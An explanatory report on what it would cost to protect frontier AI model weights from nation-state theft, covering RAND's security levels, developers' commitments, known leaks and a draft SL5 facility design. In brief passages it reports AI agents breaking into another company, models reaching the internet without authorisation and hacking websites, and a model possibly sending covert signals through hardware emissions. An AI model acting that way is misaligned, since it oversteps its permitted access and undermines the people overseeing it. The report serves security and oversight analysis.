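# The cost of securing frontier AI model weights against nation-state attackers

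## What are model weights, and what would it mean to protect them from a state?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. They set how strongly each part of the model responds to the others, and hold what the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the best current capability, mostly keep their weights secret. Intelligence services have obvious reasons to want a copy, and security researchers have been trying to work out what it would take to stop them from getting one.

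The weights start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them automatically. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, the model assigns probabilities to what comes next, and the program measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The program repeats this over an enormous body of text, on thousands of chips. Further rounds of training turn the raw text predictor into something that follows instructions and works through problems. This expensive process leaves the developer with a set of ordinary computer files.

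The files are large, though not by the standards of a data centre. Frontier developers in the United States rarely publish the size of their models, so the best current example is Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, and *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive. The released weights are compressed to roughly half a byte each. At two bytes per weight, which developers have often used, the model would take up about 5.6 terabytes.

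### What a thief gains, and what he still needs

Most of this field's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND. It argues for guarding the weights above all else because they are the one place where every expensive input comes together: the chips, the data and the research. A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training, which the report puts at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

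Besides the weights, a thief needs the model's architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, and enough computing power to run it. RAND thinks a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. It put the cost of running a model in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), which is trivial for one user but adds up for a country that wants millions of users. Anyone can now download Kimi K3's weights, which puts them in much the same position as a thief, since they have the weights without paying to train the model. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here* reports that Moonshot recommends running the model on a "supernode", a large group of chips wired to work as one machine, and that most people could not run it on a laptop.

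RAND treats the size of model weights as an advantage for the defender, since terabytes leaving a building are easier to notice than a page of notes. Size helps only if the defender monitors or caps outbound traffic. Moving two terabytes out over two months takes a steady rate of about 3 megabits per second, less than many high-definition video streams use.

### What else there is to steal

A developer has other secrets, and they behave differently. The most important are algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make training cheaper or models better. RAND left these out of its 2024 report and returned to them two years later. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that some insights fit into a short conversation, and that they sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads all at once. Dean (2025), in *Security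 Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, tries to put a number on the difference: a thief needs to carry off about 2 terabytes to get the weights and about 1 kilobyte a month to keep up with the important insights. (Dean calls this a factor of around a million. On his own figures it is two billion.)

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they are a single model that will become outdated. Stolen insights can help the thief build the next several models, provided it has the chips, data and engineers to use them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to the weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them, so the two kinds of theft partly overlap.

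Training data matters less here because developers never had exclusive control of much of it. They scrape that data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers.

A customer of a closed model sends text to the developer's servers and receives text back, but never receives the weights. The developer can log the request, refuse it or close the account. Someone who holds the weights can use the model without these controls, and can retrain it to remove any refusals the developer built in. Protecting the weights does not prevent distillation, in which a rival learns a good deal about a model by training its own model on the answers. Theft is not a concern for open-weight models such as Kimi K3, because their weights are already public.

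### How RAND sorted the attackers

"A state" is too vague a threat to design or price defenses against, so RAND sorted attacks by the resources behind them and then asked what would stop each kind.

RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were government and industry security specialists, independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. RAND used the interviews and published sources to compile 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and military takeover of the building. RAND included a vector if its use in the real world was documented, if several experts vouched for cases that never became public, or if most of those who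 commented judged it new but likely.

The experts then scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, estimating how likely it was that a single operation of that class could carry out the attack against an average technology company with ordinary defences. RAND describes the published scores as a rough centre of opinion rather than a true average, because many experts answered in words or ranges. Eight of the vectors were scored as infeasible for the three lower classes but feasible for one or both of the upper two, so a company that had only considered criminals could have overlooked all eight.

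RAND calls the five classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. The definitions are still in use: Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them unchanged.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Duration | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
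| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 | Several years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders are an imperfect fit for the third row. A disgruntled researcher doesn't have ten colleagues and a million dollars, but he already has access. RAND grouped insiders with the better-resourced attackers in that row because defending against either takes a similar investment.

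The budgets understate an attacker's resources because they cover only the one operation. Ten million dollars spread over a hundred people for a year is $100,000 each, which would barely pay their salaries. But an OC4 attacker also starts with infrastructure already in place, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications, and an OC5 attacker has expertise years ahead of anything public. RAND warns against the common habit of measuring a system's security by what it would cost to break in from scratch, since a state has already paid for most of its tools and reuses them.

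States fall into two of RAND's categories, OC4 and OC5, so "secure against a state" can mean two different things. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, and that OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. Which category a developer faces depends on how much a government wants its model, and that can change simply because the developer builds better models.

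### What a security level claims

Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. An SL3 system can likely thwart criminal syndicates and insiders, and an SL4 system can likely thwart most standard operations by leading state services. The wording is weaker for an SL5 system, which "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable institutions. A system can therefore meet SL5 even if some of these operations would succeed, and the claim that most would fail only has to be plausible.

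Each security level is defined by an outcome, which is the set of attackers it keeps out. RAND also published a benchmark for each level, a list of measures that it estimates to be the minimum for reaching that outcome. It assigned each measure to the lowest level at which attackers could feasibly use the method the measure is meant to stop, then revised the lists in rounds with the experts. A developer could implement every measure on the SL4 list and still be vulnerable to an OC4 attack through a gap that RAND didn't foresee. Cost estimates are therefore estimates of what the list costs, and completing the list may not achieve the outcome that developers want.

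RAND attached no probability to "most". Dean defines a level as a 95 percent chance of stopping an attacker of the matching class who tries to steal the weights in under two months. That is stricter than "most" on probability but probably looser on time, since an OC5 operation can run for years. The 95 percent also applies to a single attempt. If an attacker makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, so this figure is only an illustration, but it shows that a system can meet the standard for its level and still have its weights stolen.

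RAND's framework is the best available, but SL4 and SL5, the two levels that concern states, rest on informed opinion. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed about fundamentals on SL4 and SL5. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, which would mean that most of the money spent beyond SL3 is wasted. Others said that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, in which case the money spent on SL5 is wasted. There is little public evidence to settle the disagreement. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, so any estimate built on known cases is likely to be too low.

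### Two kinds of cost, and what they buy

The costs of reaching a level come in two kinds, and it helps to keep them apart.

Direct cost is the money, years of preparation, and staff that a developer or government needs, with staff ranging from guards to people who can find flaws in chips. Some of this may be more than any company can provide. RAND expected that fully reaching SL5 would require help from the national security community. In a later essay for IFP, an American think tank, researchers who worked on the 2024 report proposed a national sprint towards that level.

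The second kind is slowdown, the fraction by which security reduces the pace of research. Researchers wait for approvals, can't see what other teams are doing, or can no longer work directly with the weights. RAND says that SL4 requires sacrificing significantly more productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Its experts disagreed most about the measures that would do the most damage to productivity and working culture. For example, they disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a number in the low tens.

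A single security measure can both cost money and make work harder. RAND has since designed an SL5 data centre purpose-built for running finished models, and *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* lists limited connectivity and fixed software among its constraints. Construction would be a one-time expense, but the people using the data centre would work under those constraints every day.

Slowdown also depends on what the developer is trying to protect. Researchers can still talk freely to each other when the weights sit behind a narrow interface, but protecting insights requires limiting those conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that, at the top two levels, protecting insights will conflict with productivity more than protecting weights will. They suggest that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. An estimate of slowdown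 is hard to use if it is unclear whether it covers weights or insights.

Against both costs stands a lower chance of theft. The comparison is easiest in months of lead, the time by which one developer or country is ahead of another. Suppose security slows research by a fraction *s* for *T* months. The developer gives up *s* × *T* months of progress. Suppose also that a theft would cost it *L* months of lead, and that security lowers the chance of theft from *p* to *q*. Then, on this measure alone, security pays if

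*s* × *T* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*.

In a hypothetical example, security measures slow a developer's work by 10 percent for two years, a delay of 2.4 months. If a theft would wipe out a twelve-month lead, the measures have to cut the chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points to be worth the delay.

The inequality leaves out what a thief might do with the model besides catching up, and it is based on the assumption that the rival continues at full speed. It also leaves out direct cost, because dollars can't be added to months. But money and engineers used for security could have gone into research, so part of the direct cost eventually becomes lost pace.

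## How well protected are frontier models today?

No large American developer seems to claim that it could stop a determined state from stealing its weights. Anthropic is the most explicit about this and lists the attackers its security doesn't cover. Outsiders estimated in 2025 that most developers were at around SL2 or SL3, so the cost of stopping a state has to be counted from that level. Some developers have since announced tighter security, but outsiders can't tell how much difference it has made.

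### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic used to sort its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were numbered like RAND's levels but defined by Anthropic. It activated the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4, and still maintains it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company's previous model hadn't required ASL-3, and that the company was acting early because upcoming models might.

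Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers attacks by criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state programmes that target many organisations. It doesn't cover states that target Anthropic specifically, for instance with a new kind of attack or by recruiting an insider. It also excludes roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources.

Anthropic's standard also excludes some insiders. Until May 2025 it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders. That month Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. The change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists this as a minor revision, but AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks developers' safety commitments, disagreed in *AI companies aren't planning to secure critical model weights*. The exclusion covers people who can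 request access to systems that process the weights, and the blog thinks there are probably many of them. An outside hacker who takes over one of their accounts gets the same access, so a company that is vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. AI Lab Watch presumes that Anthropic made the change because it couldn't meet the old standard, but the argument about hacked accounts doesn't depend on the motive.

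RAND's SL3 includes stopping insiders, so despite the similar name ASL-3 asks for less on this point.

Under the plans for ASL-3 that Anthropic published in October 2024, staff would get temporary access to the weights only after giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval. Researchers would have tools that let them work without direct access to the weights, and the security team would plant fake weights to catch intruders. In the post introducing the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic said it had put ASL-3 in place on its own "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". This is useful because developers rarely say what a security level cost them, but Anthropic gave no figure, and the statement also covers its filters against misuse.

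Under its earlier policy, Anthropic planned that the next level, ASL-4 security, "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries", but it left the details for later and never added them. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 because, it said, the higher levels might be impossible for one company to reach alone. As an example, it quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible".

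Since then, Anthropic has kept two lists, one of things it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and one of things it thinks the whole industry should do. The lists differ greatly for the most dangerous models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress. For models past that threshold, the industry list includes security roughly in line with SL4. Anthropic's own list includes experimental security projects, central logs of all critical development work and some outside review, but doesn't set a security level. The company says it can't commit to the industry list unilaterally.

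Two of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. It aims to stay in line with the industry list when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also promises that if it has, or is about to have, a model that puts it clearly ahead, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one like it, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Both commitments apply when tight security would do little to weaken Anthropic's competitive position, either because it is well ahead or because its competitors carry the same burden.

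The choice of SL4 for the industry list is a bit odd. Anthropic wants developers to show that even teams backed by "top-tier states" won't become much more dangerous by stealing the weights. But RAND designed SL4 to stop a state's standard operations and SL5 to stop its top-priority ones, and an intelligence service would presumably give top priority to stealing a model that automates AI research. Anthropic does say the requirement depends on who is still a threat. If a credible safety regime bound a country or company, others would not need to defend their weights against it, and the necessary level of security could fall.

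In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as updated in October 2026, Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, including better physical security at data centres. It also thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but on these dates such systems could arrive several months before the security improvements are finished. Anthropic also says it can't assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

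Anthropic has already had to choose between ordinary and extreme security. According to its archive of *Previous goals*, it postponed the first phase of a study of isolated networks from May to September 2026 so that the same people could work on ordinary hardening first, which it judged would do more for safety in the short run. That is probably right for a company that is still closing gaps that criminals could use, but it also shows that defences against top-tier states were a low priority.

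### OpenAI, Google and the others

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, sets a "High" security standard and promises a "Critical" one later. AI Lab Watch, writing before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, complained that OpenAI didn't say which attackers the High standard should stop, and that the standard was too vague to tell whether a company met it. AI Lab Watch guessed that the measures amounted to SL2 or slightly better.

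The framework rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them. AI Lab Watch thought this threshold sounded very high. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the threshold. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists OpenAI's stricter controls for such models, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, encryption and "enhanced model weight protections". OpenAI said it was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them. It again named no class of attacker, so the controls can't be matched to a RAND level.

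By September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two routes to severe harm that the safeguards had to cover: malicious people using the model, and the model itself taking unauthorised actions. It doesn't list theft, although most of the safeguards it describes only work if the weights stay under OpenAI's control. Much of the new isolation responds to an incident shortly beforehand in which OpenAI's own agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. That isolation also makes it harder to copy the model out, but OpenAI built it to contain the model rather than to prevent theft.

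Google DeepMind is the only one of the three to use RAND's scale throughout. According to AI Lab Watch's summary, DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels that rise from about SL2 to about SL4 as models become more capable. SL4 applies once AI research proceeds more or less without humans, and SL3 applies slightly before that. DeepMind stresses that these are recommendations and gives few details of how it would carry them out.

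Meta and xAI said less about state attackers in the frameworks they published in 2025. For models at its highest risk level, Meta promised to restrict access to a small group of experts and to prevent theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI aimed to stop motivated thieves who were not working for a state.

These promises also depend on what competitors do. OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without them, though it would have to say so publicly and stay more protective than that developer. DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt something similar. Anthropic's earlier policy had a similar clause. These conditions are reasonable for a single company, which loses ground if it slows down alone, but they make a published commitment to SL4 weak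 evidence that a developer will pay for it.

### What outsiders estimate

In *Security*, a May conference talk, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were "just finishing SL2" and getting solidly to SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. She said researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops, though she expected this to stop. Thiergart talks to the people who run security at these companies because she co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. She said the estimate was her own and that no company states its level publicly.

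A month earlier, Dean had made a similar estimate. He put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 for weights and thought Google might be at SL3. He rated the first two at SL2 because of the risk from insiders. He assumed that around 1,000 employees at these companies could interact with the weights in their daily research, and that any of them might be bribed or coerced. He expected American developers to reach SL3 during 2026, mainly by restricting the high-bandwidth connections that leave their data centres.

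The two estimates agree, but they are not independent, because both drew on conversations within a small community of AI security specialists who talk to each other. Neither author tested a company's defences. The estimates also date from spring 2025. Anthropic announced ASL-3 in the same month as Thiergart's talk, and OpenAI announced its stricter controls more than a year later. A reasonable guess for late 2026 is that the leading developers are closer to SL3 than they were then. A higher estimate would require assuming that they had solved the insider problem, which Anthropic explicitly leaves out of its standard.

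### Thefts and leaks on record

As of October 2026 there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model. The known leaks came through people who had been trusted with the weights. In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Neither model was among the best of its day.

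In the best-documented theft from an American AI developer, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while working with companies in China. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Thiergart cites the case as an engineer walking "out the front door" but mistakenly calls the chip designs classified. They were trade secrets, and Ding had no security clearance to lose. He was able to copy files for about a year even though Google has one of the best security teams in the industry.

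A breach at an AI company can stay hidden from the public for more than a year. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of how the company's technology worked, but not the weights. Executives told their staff but not the public, who learned of it from *The New York Times* in July 2024.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* lists three security lapses at Anthropic in March and April 2026. A misconfigured website revealed the existence of Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, before the company was ready. Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Then an unauthorised group got access to Mythos Preview through a contractor. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes what appears to be the same breach in more detail. A few contractors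 at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview while the model's biological-weapons filters were not blocking anything. Anthropic closed the route within 90 minutes of learning about it.

Nobody took the weights in that case, and using a model through a stolen key is very different from copying it. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip, which matters more for weight security. If contractors with modest resources can go unnoticed for weeks, an intelligence service could presumably do at least as well, although a developer hopefully watches its weights more closely than its contractors' keys.

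There is other evidence that developers miss security problems. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during one evaluation, and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to go back and look. Test environments are not weight storage, but defenders also rely on noticing unexpected outbound traffic to catch someone copying terabytes of data.

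The lack of a confirmed theft by a state is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice. A company that does discover a theft has reason to keep it from customers and investors, and an intelligence service that discovers one may stay quiet to avoid revealing how it knows. RAND's experts likewise said that such attacks rarely become public.

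A made-up example shows why the lack of public reports of theft is weak evidence that frontier weights are safe. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that a state has or hasn't stolen frontier weights, and that a theft would have had a one in five chance of becoming public by now. Hearing of no theft should lower their estimate of the probability that one has happened from 50 percent to about 44 percent. To conclude from silence that the weights are safe, they would need to believe that thefts nearly always become public.

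Security professionals seem worried too. Dean polled participants at AI security workshops and reports a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, which he takes as a sign that current defences are far from adequate. The participants were making a forecast and are probably more worried than most, but they are also the people most likely to have heard about cases that never became public.

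### Who checks

Frontier developers' security has had very little independent verification. No outside body is known to have published an assessment that places a developer on RAND's scale. OpenAI's High standard includes regular audits and a public summary of their findings, but AI Lab Watch found the wording vague and said OpenAI had ignored similar commitments before. AI Lab Watch also found no mechanism for transparency or accountability in Google DeepMind's framework.

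Anthropic publishes more, releasing a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its safeguards and how well it thinks they work, with sensitive passages removed. At least 200 employees can read the full version. An outside review is mandatory only if a model has passed the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions keep readers from judging the conclusions for themselves. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review, but according to thezvi it didn't for the August 2026 report.

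Even a full review might reveal little about how well model weights are protected against theft. Anthropic wants reviewers with expertise in testing models for dangerous capabilities, which is a different skill from breaking into a data centre. It also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its own policy, but that review covers procedures rather than outcomes, so a company could pass it with security that a state would easily breach.

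Anthropic has proposed laws that would go further. Under its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights would count as a "critical safety incident". Anthropic also argues, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that developers should bring in a qualified outsider to examine their testing and risk reports and publish the findings. Such reviews would help with thefts that developers know about and with plainly false claims, but less with thefts that nobody has detected.

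The lack of checks also makes it harder for developers to trust each other's security. AI Lab Watch argues that a company can't simply demonstrate its security level, even if it wants to, so each developer has reason to suspect that the others are cutting corners. A developer that spends heavily on security therefore can't easily prove it to competitors who might otherwise match it, or find out whether they have.

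## What would have to be built to stop a top state attacker?

The leading American developers are probably near SL3, two levels below SL5, which could plausibly stop a state's top-priority operation. A developer can meet most of RAND's SL3 list with better software and stricter rules. SL4 requires different hardware and physically separate sites, and SL5 requires cutting the weights off from the outside world almost completely. Some of what SL5 requires doesn't exist yet.

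### From SL3 to SL5

At SL3 nobody can read the weights directly, including the researchers who work on them, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. RAND suggests three kinds of interface for them to use instead. One is a small set of functions that the security team has checked, such as putting text in and getting text out. Another is a server where researchers can run any code next to the weights, but RAND suggests that it release less data per year than 1 percent of the size of the weights. The last is a room with no network connection, where engineers can do anything with the weights as long as no electronic devices go in or out. RAND would allow at most 100 people to use the server and 50 to use the room, and would let only 20 make copies.

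This level already rules out some ordinary work. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying their internals, don't fit any of the three interfaces because they give the user full access to the weights. Changes to sensitive code need a second person's approval, and sensitive actions have to wait for a security review, which RAND admits may take a while.

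At SL4, RAND no longer accepts assurances that depend on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. The weights sit in physically separate setups with a few managed connections to the outside. These connections run through simple devices that can't execute arbitrary code, and the hardware limits how fast data can leave. RAND also wants confidential computing, meaning chip features that keep the weights encrypted and hidden from the rest of the machine while the model runs. Nobody may bring phones or laptops into the area. Changes to the interface code must wait at least 24 hours so that several people have a chance to object.

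RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet these requirements. It also doubts that popular machine-learning software would pass the security review, because it depends on so many outside components. A developer would have to secure all of them or write its own software. The security team would also get a veto over product and workplace decisions, even commercially important ones.

At SL5, every copy of the weights sits either on a completely isolated network or inside a sealed device that can run the model but can't release its weights. RAND expects developers to do their training and some of their research on the isolated network, and to serve customers from the sealed devices. Even the most trusted staff never work with the system alone. If staff lose a key, they lose the data for good. Engineers can't plug in an outside device to repair the isolated system, even during a critical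 outage.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the weights | A few central stores on dedicated machines | Physically separate setups with few connections | An isolated network or sealed devices |
| Suggested cap on outgoing data | 1% of the weights' size a year, where researchers can run any code | 5% a year across all connections, enforced by hardware | As SL4, plus 50 GB a month from the isolated network |
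| Hardware | From reputable suppliers | Audited and validated | Key parts mathematically proven correct |
| Physical access | Guards or locks at all times | No one or two people can get in without further approval | Armed guards, and nobody inside alone |
| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The last row may be the most demanding. RAND counts a layer as independent only if the security team believes it would hold even if every other layer failed. The number of layers doubles at each step because top states are likely to have many zero-days, which are flaws a product's maker doesn't know about. An attacker with two suitable zero-days could get through two layers.

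### The SL5 Task Force's design

RAND lists the parts but doesn't say how a working research company would fit them together. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have drafted a plan for the SL5 Task Force, whose technical group has grown to about 100 people. The draft is version 0.1 and covers only what a developer would have to start years in advance, such as buildings and chips. They thank OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security for contributing, but note that contributors may not endorse everything in it.

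The design is mainly for a developer that is close to automating its own research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a developer to get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so their protected network has no public-facing parts. The developer could presumably still sell access to weaker models from ordinary data centres, but not to the model it most wants to protect.

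Besides the weights, the plan covers research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, and it aims to prevent sabotage as well as theft. This makes it more demanding than RAND's list in some places, and some of its cost would go toward protecting things other than the weights.

### A network inside a network

The outer part of the design is an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. The developer builds, trains and internally uses its protected models there. The air gap removes a remote hacker's usual way in, but it also prevents staff on the network from searching the web, using online tools or downloading software when they need it. Anything from outside waits in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and people review what the screening flags.

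The network can still span several cities, with encrypted links between offices and data centres. Each link can use two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that anyone can secure long-distance links against a state, even with several such devices in a row, and list this as one of their main open questions.

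The protected network contains weight enclaves, which hold every system that needs direct access to the weights. These include the systems for training, fine-tuning, running the model, and mechanistic interpretability, which is the study of a model's inner workings. Most researchers would work outside the enclaves and send requests in. An attacker who took over one of their computers could query the model but would not get a copy of it.

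Each enclave has to be in a single physical facility, though the draft doesn't specify whether a separate rack, room or building is enough to isolate it. Enclaves at different sites can't have a direct network connection to each other. Data too large for the outbound limit has to be moved on encrypted drives.

This rule could prevent a developer from training one model across several sites. The sites must keep their copies of the model in sync by exchanging updates to the weights, and a full set of updates is about as large as the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their design may make such training infeasible. They speculate that some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, could work with one exchange a day on physical drives.

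### How slowly data would have to leave

The outbound limit is useful because it works even if nobody notices the thief. A 10-terabyte file, enough for five trillion weights at two bytes each, takes about 22 hours to copy out at 1 gigabit per second. At 1 megabit per second it takes about two and a half years, by which time the developer has probably trained several better models.

The estimate of two and a half years is too optimistic, though. Compressed models still work fairly well, so RAND advises assuming that a thief will copy only four bits of each weight, which would cut this file to 2.5 terabytes. Part of a model may also be dangerous. RAND therefore suggests treating the weights as at most a tenth of their actual size. At 1 megabit per second, a thief could extract 1 terabyte in about three months, and an OC5 operation can last for years.

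A token of English is about four characters, or 32 bits without compression, so a link of 1 megabit per second can carry about 31,000 tokens per second. The table compares this with a gigabit link and with RAND's suggested SL4 cap, calculated first from the full file size and then from the reduced size.

| Outbound limit | 10 TB leaves in | 1 TB leaves in | Text tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
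| 1 gigabit per second | 22 hours | 2 hours | 31 million |
| 1 megabit per second | 2.5 years | 3 months | 31,000 |
| 127 kilobits per second (5% of 10 TB a year) | 20 years | 2 years | 4,000 |
| 13 kilobits per second (5% of 1 TB a year) | 200 years | 20 years | 400 |

One megabit per second is enough for more than 5,000 people to read the model's answers non-stop at 250 words a minute. Researchers could chat with the model, test it and have it review their code, as long as they only needed text back.

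AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, would reach the limit much sooner. If each agent sends 50 tokens per second, the link can carry about 600 of them, or eight under the strictest cap in the table. Compression would raise these numbers several times over. But a company automating its research may want many thousands of agents, so the limit is most restrictive in the situation the design is meant for.

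Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to save bandwidth. The developer could move systems that use a lot of data into the enclave, or send out only the model's answers without its reasoning. The protected model could also send out just a plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside the enclave would carry out. These workarounds seem plausible, but they involve either running more code inside the enclave or having weaker models do the work outside it.

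A strict bandwidth limit would rule out some uses entirely. Serving a million customers at 50 tokens per second each requires 1.6 gigabits per second, and a link that fast could also carry away the whole 10-terabyte weights file in about 14 hours. At 1 megabit per second, a single exchange of corrections between two training sites would take two and a half years.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought the limits were an incredibly useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. Given the numbers above, the two groups could partly be thinking of different users. A limit of one megabit per second wouldn't hinder a few hundred researchers reading text, but it would rule out a public service.

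Nobody has settled on the right limit. Thiergart and colleagues leave it blank, to be set according to the model's size and the threat. RAND says its 5 percent figure needs more research, and its numbers are somewhat inconsistent. At SL5 it would allow 50 gigabytes a month out of an isolated network, which over a year is 6 percent of a 10-terabyte model but 60 percent of a 1-terabyte model. RAND seems to rely more on requiring several people to approve each transfer out of the isolated network.

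The approach also depends on models being much larger than the outputs people need from them. RAND warns that output limits may become impractical if much smaller models become dangerous.

### Working in a shielded building

Computers give off faint radio signals and draw varying amounts of power, and a skilled eavesdropper can sometimes use these to work out what a machine is processing. Thiergart and colleagues therefore base their buildings on the US government's rules for SCIFs, the rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier with radio shielding and soundproofing. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which stops an intruder from slipping in behind someone else.

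Racks in the enclaves get a second layer of shielding, which weakens signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. One reason for the extra layer is that an advanced AI model might learn to send messages by varying the emissions of the machine it runs on.

These rules apply to more than the data centre. Every computer with network access to the protected secrets, including those on researchers' desks, has to be in a shielded area. Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls are banned there. Researchers can't work on the protected network from home, and calling a colleague at another site becomes harder. Taken literally, the draft also requires an escort for anyone in these areas who lacks the highest of its five levels of clearance.

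It is unclear how much of this a developer needs if it only wants to prevent theft of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues say that which SCIF rules it should follow depends on whether it also wants to protect its algorithms and guard against sabotage. They also haven't decided how strongly the racks should be shielded. They would let the company's own security chief certify the building, but aren't sure how much assurance that provides compared with government approval.

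### Signed code and isolated chips

Inside a weight enclave, machines run only programs that the developer has tested, approved and cryptographically signed. This protects against intruders and insiders running their own programs to copy the weights. It also means researchers can't code interactively inside the enclave, typing a few lines and looking at the result before deciding what to try next, because each new piece of code must first be tested and signed.

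People who study a model's inner workings would probably suffer the most, since their work is exploratory and needs direct access to the weights. The Task Force is considerably stricter about code than RAND, whose isolated room lets engineers run whatever they like. Researchers and AI models can still experiment rapidly outside the enclaves, running unreviewed code in confined environments with limited privileges.

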